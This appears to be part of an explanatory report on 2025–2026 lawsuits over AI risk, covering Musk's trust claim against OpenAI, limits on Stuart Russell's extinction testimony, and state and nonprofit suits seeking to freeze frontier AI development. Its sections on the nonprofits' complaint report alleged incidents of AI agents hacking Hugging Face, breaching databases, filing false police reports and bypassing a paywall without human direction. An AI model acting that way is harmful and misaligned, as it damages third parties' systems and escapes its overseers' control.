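The judge declined to rule on the political question because Hunt's lack of standing had already decided the matter and Hunt might change his complaint. OpenAI and other developers can raise that defence again. Hunt permanently lost the public trust claim, since that doctrine binds the state and its agencies and he had sued a private company, but he could refile the other four claims. He filed a new complaint and again asked for an immediate order, and on 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining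 Order* (2025). A week later, OpenAI repeated the two arguments that had succeeded in September. Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports OpenAI's position that Hunt's possible future harms were not injuries and that an order against one company would not cure them.

### Why AI's dangers came up in Musk's lawsuit

Unlike Hunt, Elon Musk had a direct connection to OpenAI, having helped found it as a nonprofit in 2015 and contributed $38 million over its first years. He first sued in a California state court in early 2024, alleging breach of contract and related wrongs, according to Akin's *Elon Musk Drops Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. He withdrew that suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024). He sued again in federal court later in 2024, and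 that case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. When someone gives money for a particular charitable purpose and the recipients accept it on those terms, they must use it for that purpose, even if they later find a more profitable use for it. Musk said that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had taken his money for a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity, then turned the nonprofit into a business. Altman and OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever.

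According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), the court would have had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust and, if so, whether Altman and Brockman violated it when they restructured OpenAI and the nonprofit's board lost sole control of the business. Musk also accused them of unjust enrichment, which means keeping gains that in fairness belong to someone else. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk sought $150 billion for a charitable trust, an end to the for-profit structure, and Altman's removal from the board.

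Musk's lawyers had an obvious reason for wanting to talk about the dangers of AI. The founders had said that they wanted to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, safely and for everyone's benefit. AGI usually means AI that matches or surpasses people across most mental tasks. Musk told jurors that he had wanted a counterweight to Google. He had come to think that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was not worried enough about the risks. If AGI could kill everyone, a donor would have good reason to insist that a charity control it. The danger therefore makes Musk's version of the original bargain more believable and a breach of it look much worse.

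The court could have decided the claim, though, without knowing whether the danger was real. Suppose a donor gives money to a charity that tracks asteroids, and the directors use it to start a mining company. A judge would need to know the terms of the gift and what the directors did with it, but not how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth.

Two groups of outsiders made related arguments in amicus briefs well before the trial. Encode, a youth-led nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, filed one in December 2024 supporting Musk's request for an injunction against OpenAI's restructuring. It argued that if AGI was close, the public had a strong interest in having a charity control it, because a charity's directors must put its mission ahead of investors' returns. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025 but offered an early trial. A month later, twelve former OpenAI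 employees filed their own brief. They wrote that OpenAI's leaders had treated control by the nonprofit as essential to the mission and had used it to recruit staff.

Encode's argument is conditional, and the judge could consider either brief without estimating the chance of extinction. The former employees' first-hand knowledge of what OpenAI's leaders had told staff was more useful on the question of the charitable trust, but the jury could not treat their brief as evidence.

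### The limits on extinction testimony

Musk's only expert witness on AI was Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had helped prepare the 2023 pause letter. Russell's written report for the case discussed catastrophic scenarios, and OpenAI's lawyers asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep them from the jury. On 30 April 2026, she ruled that Russell could not talk about extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

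Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, objected that the judge was hiding scientifically accepted risks from the jury. She replied that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible". When Molo said the extinction scenarios were "real risks", she answered that she believed he might believe that. He told her that many experts all over the world believed it too, and said, "We all could die because of AI." The judge pointed out that Musk was building an AI company himself, and said some people would not want to put the future of humanity in his hands. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* also reported that last remark.

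The exchange suggests that the judge left out evidence of extinction risk because it didn't bear on the claims, which were about a charitable trust. Her words about credible risks could be read as a finding that the risk of extinction wasn't credible, but she didn't need to decide that to exclude the evidence. "There are risks, sure," she said, but "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She did not want the lawyers to exploit the issue in her courtroom, and she said that a federal court might hold a trial on AI's dangers one day.

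The testimony also clearly risked being unfair to OpenAI, because jurors who had just heard a famous scientist explain how everyone might die might want to punish the company whether or not it had promised Musk anything. Molo fairly complained that without it the jury would get an incomplete picture of why OpenAI's founders cared so much about who controlled the company, but jurors could learn about the founders' fears from the founders themselves.

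Musk had already testified that AI "could also kill everyone". He said it would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year, and that he had long had "extreme concerns". ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) described this as skirting the judge's guidance. Jurors could treat Musk's fear as evidence of why he gave the money, without asking whether he was right to be afraid, but the same statement from Russell, an expert witness, would have been evidence that the danger exists.

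Russell testified on 4 May. He told jurors about racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, cyberattacks, misaligned AI, and people whose attachment to a chatbot ended in psychosis. He said the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and an increasing lead over everyone else. He saw a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", as quoted in eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). According to ABC News, he also said that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself threatening humanity, which was about as close as he could get to the forbidden subject of extinction without describing how people would die.

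The ban on extinction scenarios probably mattered less to Musk's case than the limits of Russell's assignment. eWeek noted that Russell was not there to examine OpenAI's corporate documents in detail or assess its internal safety policies. He could explain why companies in a race find it hard to be careful, but a longer list of dangers would not have helped prove that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to Musk.

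### Russell on percentages

Russell had discussed extinction at more length five months earlier, in testimony he gave on 2 December 2025. The testimony became public during the case, and PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes it, calling it "pre-trial testimony". Its question-and-answer form would fit a deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial, but the magazine doesn't use that term.

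The questioner asked whether there was any "scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on AGI extinction risk". Russell called this the right question but did not offer a method. He said he couldn't tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. He gave the example of a 25 percent figure, which he attributed to the economist Daron Acemoglu, and said it could only be a best guess based on everything Acemoglu knew. Asked again, Russell said giving a percentage was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work".

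Russell instead compared the risk from AI with the small background risk of extinction that people already live with, from asteroids and similar causes. He thought humanity would accept a risk from AI of around 1 in 100 million per year, and nothing he had heard from the heads of AI companies or other experts gave him reason to believe the actual risk was anywhere near that low.

A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years, the bottom of the range that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September 2026, is about 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is a million times the limit Russell thinks people would accept. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times that limit. Russell can therefore admit that nobody has a reliable percentage and still conclude that developers should not make their systems more capable until they know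 how to make them safe.

Russell did not show that people would choose the limit he gave. An asteroid offers no benefits, whereas AI might cure diseases, and some people would accept a larger risk for that, though others exposed to the same risk might not. His argument also depends on requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe. No developer could show that a new and poorly understood technology carries an annual risk below 1 in 100 million, so in practice his standard would rule out more capable systems until scientists understand them much better. Russell would probably welcome that result. In a lawsuit, however, the plaintiff normally has to prove the danger ("What must a plaintiff prove about a disaster that has not happened?").

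Russell's answers also suggest that Musk may have lost less than Molo thought when the judge restricted the testimony. If Russell had told the jury that AI could kill everyone, OpenAI's lawyers could have asked him how likely that was and then read out his own words about guesses.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue under the statute of limitations but did not file until 2024. OpenAI had created its for-profit business in 2019, and its lawyers argued that Musk had known all along that the company might not stay a pure nonprofit. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).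 The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust also failed.

The deadline settled the case, so the jury did not rule on whether a charitable trust had existed or whether anyone had broken it. It also did not rule on AI's dangers, which the judge had told the lawyers to avoid. The verdict therefore supports neither the claim that a court has dismissed the fear of extinction nor the claim that the trial exposed OpenAI as a threat to humanity.

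Musk's lawyer said afterwards that he reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn a finding of fact supported by good evidence. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

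## What do the 2026 lawsuits to halt AI development claim?

Between June and November 2026, nine American states and four nonprofits brought ten lawsuits asking judges to limit the development of new AI models. OpenAI is a defendant in all of them. The plaintiffs rely mainly on consumer protection law and sued in state courts, unlike Hunt and the privacy plaintiffs, who had sued in federal court. Their allegations are unproven, and the limits they want differ considerably.

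| Plaintiffs | Defendants | Court | Legal basis | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June; motion on 28 September | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Circuit court, Highlands County | Florida's consumer protection law; public nuisance | No new models without independent safeguards and approval |
| Eight states, 14 October | OpenAI | Each state's own courts | Consumer protection laws | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |
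| Four nonprofits, 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | San Francisco Superior Court | California's Unfair Competition Law, with public nuisance as part of the claim | No models more capable than the companies' current best; no AI directing AI research by itself |

### Florida v. OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) largely argues that ChatGPT does not live up to its advertising. OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and Altman promoted one version as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The complaint cites a study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors on about 45 percent of questions about world events. It also describes attorneys whom courts fined for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented.

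The most serious allegations concern deaths. The state says that ChatGPT told a Texas teenager he could safely combine two drugs, and that it helped a suicidal 16-year-old plan his death. It also says that the chatbot told the man accused of the 2025 Florida State University shooting how to operate a handgun, minutes before the attack, which killed two people and wounded six.

Florida's consumer protection law forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. The state alleges deception because ChatGPT's advertising did not match the product. It alleges unfairness because, it argues, ChatGPT causes substantial harm that outweighs its benefits and that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. The state also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance. It seeks to hold Altman personally liable for his "utter disregard for the risk to human life", and alleges that he himself chose which features went into production.

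The complaint's opening summary of the harm identifies the victims as people who used ChatGPT or were attacked by someone who did. It describes the race to build more powerful AI as OpenAI's motive for being careless, not as a danger in itself.

By late September, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in protest, and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower progress. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction. In the 39-page motion, quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, the state's lawyers cite the hack and repeat Coxon's charge that OpenAI and Anthropic are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". They write that OpenAI claims it cannot stop its "potentially civilization-ending endeavors"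 unless the government forces it to.

"Potentially civilization-ending" is Florida's description, but it appears in a sentence about what OpenAI claims, so a hurried reader could mistake it for OpenAI's own admission. Florida also says in the motion that OpenAI admits it provides a service "without fully knowing how it works". WLRN traces that line to comments by Altman and other technology leaders that AI is advancing so fast that countries need to work together on safety. Those comments are not an admission about how ChatGPT works, although Stuart Russell did say in his testimony for Musk's case that people don't understand how these systems work.

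Florida argues that OpenAI wants to be stopped. Its lawyers write that the company has asked the government to "tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and that the attorney general is "answering your cry for help". The argument is rhetorically effective because OpenAI's leaders have asked for rules, but they wanted those rules to bind their competitors too. An order against OpenAI alone would leave Anthropic and Google free to continue, and the companies say that fear of falling behind competitors makes it hard to slow down.

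Only one of the six orders that Florida wants would affect new models. The other five would bar OpenAI from:

- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
- collecting data from children under 13 without written notice of what it collects and how it uses it;
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, or failing to warn that it is unsafe and unreliable;
- pretending that ChatGPT has human attributes;
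- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

A judge could grant all five requests without deciding whether AI threatens civilisation. The requests also follow directly from the June complaint, which was about deceived consumers and vulnerable children.

The requested order on new models is much broader. In WLRN's wording, it would bar OpenAI from developing "any" AI models without independent safeguards and approval. Read literally, that would cover a small speech transcription program as well as a successor to GPT-6. To grant the request, the judge would probably have to narrow it, for example to models above some level of capability, and specify who would give the approval and what they would check. Even the motion's most dramatic passage returns to the harm that OpenAI might do to "Floridians", because the attorney general is suing on their behalf rather than for humanity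 as a whole.

Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times. Uthmeier has also asked for new legislation, and in September he called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity.

### The eight state suits

On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that the company failed to protect vulnerable users, including children and the elderly, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*. They also allege that ChatGPT coached users, some of them teenagers, to harm themselves or others, Hindustan Times reports. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

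That last demand, a ban on self-improving models, has little to do with the injuries the states describe. A chatbot can encourage a teenager to hurt himself without being able to improve itself, so the ban would not have prevented that harm. The states could argue that a company that cannot keep a chatbot from giving such advice should not be trusted with a system that redesigns itself. That is a reasonable argument about how careful OpenAI is, but it would be more persuasive if the same failures caused both problems, for instance if OpenAI had cut short the chatbot's safety tests before releasing it and was now doing the same with self-improving models.

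A judge would also have to decide what "self-improving" means. Programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code, including code for training the next model. Few people would call that self-improvement if an engineer chooses every experiment and reviews every change, but most would if the AI system chose the experiments, ran them and trained its own successor. Much of the work lies in between, so the effect of the order would depend on how much of it the judge counted as self-improvement.

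The order's effect would depend just as much on how a judge interpreted the word "ensure". Engineers can test how a model behaves in many situations, but they have no accepted way to prove that it will behave well in all the others. If the judge required proof, the order would amount to a ban, but if favourable test results were enough, OpenAI might be able to comply using evaluations it already runs.

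The eight cases are in eight court systems, so OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another. But the company develops each new model once for all its customers, so an order from one court could affect users everywhere if the judge has the power to restrict OpenAI's work outside that state.

### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

The four nonprofits that sued on 12 November centred their case on the danger to humanity. They are Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns to protect children from harm online; the Alliance for Secure AI; and Irreplaceable Education Fund. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The nonprofits sued shortly after Democrats won control of Congress, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit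 could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs begin the complaint with incidents they attribute to AI agents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they allege that agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The plaintiffs then quote the companies' leaders. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Google DeepMind published a paper on AI harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

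The plaintiffs also cite employees who resigned. David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI, warned in October of risks "much larger, for example, than a single nuclear power station melting down", as quoted by Common Dreams. The plaintiffs call the situation "insane" and "blatantly illegal", and say that no other industry is allowed to treat developing products "that could kill us all" as inevitable.

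The incidents and the warnings support different parts of the case. Engineers can investigate the incidents, and the companies have publicly acknowledged some of them. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and said that agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". If proved, the incidents would show that AI agents have broken into computer systems without instructions to do so. The plaintiffs rely on the warnings to support the claim that AI could kill everyone, which the incidents would not prove (see "Which technical threat models stand behind the claims?").

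The evidence is also uneven across the defendants. According to the news reports the plaintiffs cite, each of the five incidents in their opening paragraph involved an agent from OpenAI or Anthropic. The plaintiffs say "several" companies were investigating thousands of similar events. But to win against Google, Meta and SpaceX, they will need to show what those companies did wrong, not only that competitors lost control of their agents.

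The plaintiffs agree with the companies' warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." A company that denies the danger in court would have to explain why its chief executive has spent years warning about it. But a company could accept the warnings and still contest the suit by saying that they were about future systems, that it made them to encourage regulation, and that it is working to prevent the harm. The section "Do lawsuits and campaigns represent expert opinion accurately?" covers whether the complaint quotes the executives fairly.

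#### Five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful

The plaintiffs want the court to find five practices unlawful, as listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying systems that break into other people's computers;
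- deploying systems that can get beyond their developers' control.

The hacking claim is the easiest to connect to something that has already happened, since breaking into computers is illegal and the plaintiffs can name the targets. But the companies could still dispute the word "deploying". OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it might argue that it had not deployed them. The plaintiffs could reply that agents with a route to the internet can harm strangers whether or not their developer has released them to customers. That seems right as a matter of safety, but a judge would have to decide whether testing such agents legally counts as deploying them.

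The claims about self-improvement and general intelligence are much bolder, because they would make some research illegal before anyone releases the result. Companies might reasonably disagree about whether a project aims at general intelligence. Meta could describe a model as a better assistant, while its critics called it a step towards superintelligence. If the research is unlawful because of its goal, the capabilities of the finished model might not settle the argument.

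#### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The nonprofits make only one legal claim about the five practices, under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Nagle's *Just the Docs*, a summary by the legal website Just Security. The law allows courts to stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Claims under it often rely on violations of other laws. For example, if a dry cleaner illegally pours solvent down the drain, the dumping can also be an unlawful business practice, and a court can order the owner to stop.

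The unfair competition claim rests mainly on public nuisance. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. They cite past incidents and possible future harm. In California, a private party can normally sue directly over a public nuisance only if it suffered a special injury that the general public did not. Bringing the nuisance claim under the Unfair Competition Law may help the nonprofits avoid that requirement, though that law has its own injury requirement.

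Athrappully reports that the plaintiffs also accuse the companies of violating California's public policies of promoting the safe development of frontier AI, keeping businesses from creating public nuisances, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. The first policy could also help the companies, because a state that promotes safe development presumably wants AI to be developed. The defendants could argue that legislators chose to regulate the work when they could have banned it. The plaintiffs would have to answer that nobody can currently develop frontier AI safely. They do allege that the companies have "no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

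They cite another California law, which says that a company that developed an AI system cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could not, for instance, defend itself over the July attack by saying that its agents acted on their own. The law rules out that defence, but it does not establish that the company did anything wrong. It also concerns harm to a plaintiff, and the nonprofits are not the organisations whose computers the agents attacked.

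#### Diverted resources

The nonprofits say they have been injured because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten, according to HeadTopics. In *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI*, Hayes quotes them on "near-daily crises" that took up their money and staff.

Hunt lost in Hawaii because the harms he predicted were speculative and not particular to him. The nonprofits can point to money they have already spent. If Heat Initiative planned a campaign about social media and then moved the staff to work on chatbots, its budget and payroll would be evidence of a real cost that the court could assess without predicting the future.

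The companies can object that advocacy groups exist to respond to new dangers. A group that campaigns for children's safety would be expected to work on chatbots once children began using them. If every such response counted as an injury, an advocacy group could gain the right to sue any company by spending money to oppose it. The nonprofits therefore need to show that they changed their plans because the companies' conduct forced them to, and not simply because they chose a new priority ("What must a plaintiff prove about a disaster that has not happened?").

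#### The freeze

The plaintiffs want an immediate injunction that would bar the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than any of their current models. They also want to bar AI systems from "autonomously directing AI research", in Nagle's words. People could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they are. The freeze would last long enough for safety measures to catch up, according to HeadTopics.

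A limit on capability would be easier for a judge to enforce than the eight states' condition about human values. Companies routinely publish test scores for their models, so the court could compare a new model with an old one. Some cases would still be difficult. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at writing, or equally good at both but ten times cheaper to run, which would let a company use far more copies of it. It might also be better at refusing dangerous requests because it understands them better, and a freeze that covered it would keep a safer product off the market.

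The freeze would also keep the defendants with the strongest models ahead of the others if each company had to stay at the level of its own best model. Developers outside the lawsuit, including Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company DeepSeek, could continue. If DeepSeek overtook all five defendants during the freeze, the main effect might be to change which company builds the dangerous system.

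Supporters of the suit can reply that even a partial freeze would buy time, because the five defendants include most of the leading developers. How much time depends on how far behind other developers are and how quickly they could catch up without new American models to learn from. The benefit also depends on what the companies do with the time, since the nonprofits want safety measures to catch up but a freeze alone would not require anyone to develop them.

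The plaintiffs' statements suggest that they want the freeze for different reasons. In a press release that Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable Education Fund wants the public to have a say in AI's future "instead of leaving it to a handful of billionaire Big Tech CEOs". Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative talks about chatbots that push children towards suicide. Platkin refers to products with "the potential to exterminate the human race". Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could still support the suit for Aroneanu's or Istook's reasons, much as many people signed the pause letter because of harms that were already happening.

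The press release is also worded more cautiously on extinction than Platkin's quotation suggests. It says that, according to experts, the inability to control advanced AI is "likely" to cause devastating harm and "could even" result in human extinction. Many people who disagree about the extinction claim might accept the claim about devastating harm.

### The suit over an alleged agreement to slow down

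Another lawsuit accuses some of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, reports that the alleged agreement is between Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google. It does not include Meta, which the nonprofits sued. This allegation is also unproven.

Antitrust law often forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, since customers can end up paying more or waiting longer for something better. CBS News notes that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have all voiced support for an industrywide slowdown. But saying publicly that everyone should slow down is different from agreeing with competitors to do it. Each company might also have paused some of its work for its own reasons, such as a security failure.

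The two lawsuits seem to make opposite complaints, but a court could in principle uphold both, because the companies might have illegally agreed to delay a few models while continuing to build others that are unacceptably dangerous. The nonprofits' suit could also solve the antitrust problem that the other suit raises. If a judge ordered all five defendants to stop, they would be obeying the court rather than carrying out a deal with their rivals. Such an order might help a chief executive who sincerely wanted a slowdown but feared antitrust liability, though it could cost the company a lot of money.

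### How the companies responded

Responding to Florida's motion, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told reporters that the company had paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. He also said OpenAI wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

Bot Mutiny places the pause after Florida's motion, which could suggest that the lawsuit caused it. But Pusateri said that OpenAI had announced the pause on the Friday, three days before Uthmeier filed. The pause weakens the argument that OpenAI will never stop unless a government forces it to. However, it does not give Florida what it asked for, because OpenAI, rather than someone independent, decides when its safeguards are good enough. Who decides would matter most if OpenAI's engineers wanted more time and its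 executives were worried about losing customers to Anthropic.

Pusateri's "one company" remark is a fair objection to Florida's suit, but it would not help OpenAI much against the nonprofits, who also sued its main American competitors. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the eight states' suits, according to Hindustan Times. Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other four companies did not immediately respond. A day after the nonprofits sued, no defendant had filed a response and Bot Mutiny had found no reported ruling. That is normal so early in a case and is not evidence of how strong the companies' defence is.

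Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had responded more generally in August, three months before the nonprofits sued. In a post that Athrappully quotes, he objected to the argument that AI is so dangerous that the only safe option is "an extreme concentration of power". He wrote that people had feared earlier technologies, and that each time more people had ended up sharing in greater prosperity, health and freedom.

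The historical argument is weak evidence about extinction, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. It is better evidence against the milder fear that a new technology will leave most people permanently poorer. Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power is harder to dismiss, and it applies to the nonprofits' freeze, which would stop trailing companies from catching up with the leaders.

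The companies can also point to the voluntary accord that several technology leaders signed with President Trump in late September. It calls on them to set up internal controls, use outside evaluators and auditors, and meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Amodei told reporters at the time that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". A company would face no penalty under the accord for dropping its outside evaluators, but it could be held in contempt of court for defying an injunction.

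## What must a plaintiff prove about a disaster that has not happened?

Courts mostly deal with injuries that people have already suffered. Someone who sues to prevent human extinction asks a judge to act on a prediction, and legal rules differ in what they require of that prediction. Some are very hard for an extinction claim to satisfy, though a plaintiff can avoid several of these by choosing the right court and legal claim.

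### The Large Hadron Collider case

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Honolulu to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on. They said its collisions might destroy the Earth by creating a microscopic black hole or setting off one of two other runaway processes. The government answered with a CERN safety report that found "no basis for any concerns".

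In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the plaintiffs challenged CERN's collider on the French-Swiss border under a U.S. law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. American agencies had paid $531 million towards the collider, less than a tenth of its construction cost, and had no vote in CERN's council. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that this involvement was not a major federal action and dismissed the suit. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that policy disagreements belonged in the political process.

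She also rejected an appeal to Europe's precautionary principle, because it was not part of American law. Tamlyn Hunt, who later sued OpenAI in the same court, had tried to get Hawaii's legislature to adopt that principle for AI. In his essay for *Scientific American*, he explained it as acting before harm occurs, since afterwards may be too late. Unlike a legislature, a judge generally cannot adopt such a rule and has to apply existing law.

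Wagner appealed and lost again, for a different reason. In *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that he had no standing because he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. They added that an environmental study by the American government would not have affected CERN, which controlled the collider and was not properly before the court.

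Several physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, had filed a brief against Wagner. According to Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which represented them, they did so partly because the plaintiffs had misinterpreted an earlier submission of theirs as support.

The appeal judges marked their decision non-precedential, so later judges need not follow it. Part of it also wouldn't apply to AI developers, because the nonprofits and the states are suing the companies that build the models. The part about speculative fear is a bigger problem for these plaintiffs, and it is close to the reason Hunt lost in 2025.

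### How likely and how soon

A plaintiff in federal court must show an injury, a causal link between it and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling would help. A future injury can count. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court said that a future injury must be "certainly impending", but acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of injury.

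Courts have let plaintiffs sue over some very small risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, although the estimated lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule was only about 1 in 200,000 per person. The group had nearly half a million members, so at least two of them could be expected to get skin cancer because of it.

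That reasoning does not apply to extinction. Skin cancer affects only some people, so a larger group is more likely to include a victim. Extinction would kill every member or none, so an organisation with a million members is no more likely to include a victim than one with ten. The cancer estimate also came from measurements of ozone, sunlight and disease, and nobody has comparable data on AI takeovers.

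The fact that extinction would happen to everyone is less of an obstacle. Federal judges reject "generalised grievances", such as a citizen's wish that the government obey the law. But the Supreme Court has said that a widely shared harm can still be concrete, and death is clearly a concrete injury.

The timing is harder to establish. Suppose AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction within 100 years (for where such a figure comes from, see "What do AI researchers answer when asked for a probability?"). If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the chance of surviving the century is (1 − *r*)^100 = 0.95, so *r* is about 0.05 percent. Over a three-year lawsuit, the risk would be about 0.15 percent, or 1 in 650. A judge could reasonably say that extinction is not "certainly impending".

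A constant rate makes sense for asteroids, because the chance of an impact changes little from year to year, but it is doubtful for AI. People who fear extinction from AI mostly think that today's models could not cause it but much more powerful ones might, so they expect the risk to be concentrated around the time when someone builds those models. If the whole 5 percent fell within a single decade, the risk would be about 0.5 percent a year during that decade and zero in every other year. The danger would then be ten times more imminent than under a constant rate if the decade started tomorrow, and not imminent at all if it started in 2080.

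Another reason to doubt the constant rate is that observers should lower their estimates if very capable AI systems run safely for twenty years. Some of the 5 percent for AI is probably ignorance about whether such systems would turn on people at all. In *The Black Hole Case*, an article on how courts should handle the collider, the law professor Johnson (2009) similarly points out that the laws of physics either allow dangerous black holes or they don't, and that the probability only measures our ignorance.

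Plaintiffs can also argue that judges should look at when people lose the chance to prevent the harm, rather than when the harm occurs. If an AI system escaped human control in 2028 and killed everyone in 2040, an injunction in 2035 would be useless. The argument seems logically right to me, but plaintiffs would still have to show that the point of no return is near.

### State courts and diverted resources

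Federal standing rules come from the US Constitution's limits on federal judges, and they do not bind state courts. This is one reason plaintiffs and defendants fight over where a case is heard. OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court in July, arguing that one of its ten claims depended on a federal law about children's data (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). A federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Either way, an attorney general who enforces a state's consumer law does not need an injury of his own.

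Voters tightened California's Unfair Competition Law in 2004, and private plaintiffs must now show that they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting resources to respond to the practice. The doctors' association had spent staff time helping members deal with the insurer's policy on referrals. The court considered this enough because the association was pursuing a genuine mission that it already had, and the work was separate from preparing the lawsuit.

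The nonprofits suing the AI companies therefore have a good chance of establishing standing if their records show such work. Federal judges might be stricter, since the US Supreme Court said in 2024 that a group of anti-abortion doctors could not "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against a drug. The nonprofits would also have to link their spending to each defendant. A month's work on the Hugging Face attack is spending that OpenAI caused, and it is hard to see how it would support a claim against Meta. The Alliance for Secure AI may have trouble saying what it diverted resources from if it always worked on AI safety.

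This test does not concern extinction, so a group could meet it with its payroll records and argue about extinction only once it is in court.

### Stopping a nuisance before anyone is hurt

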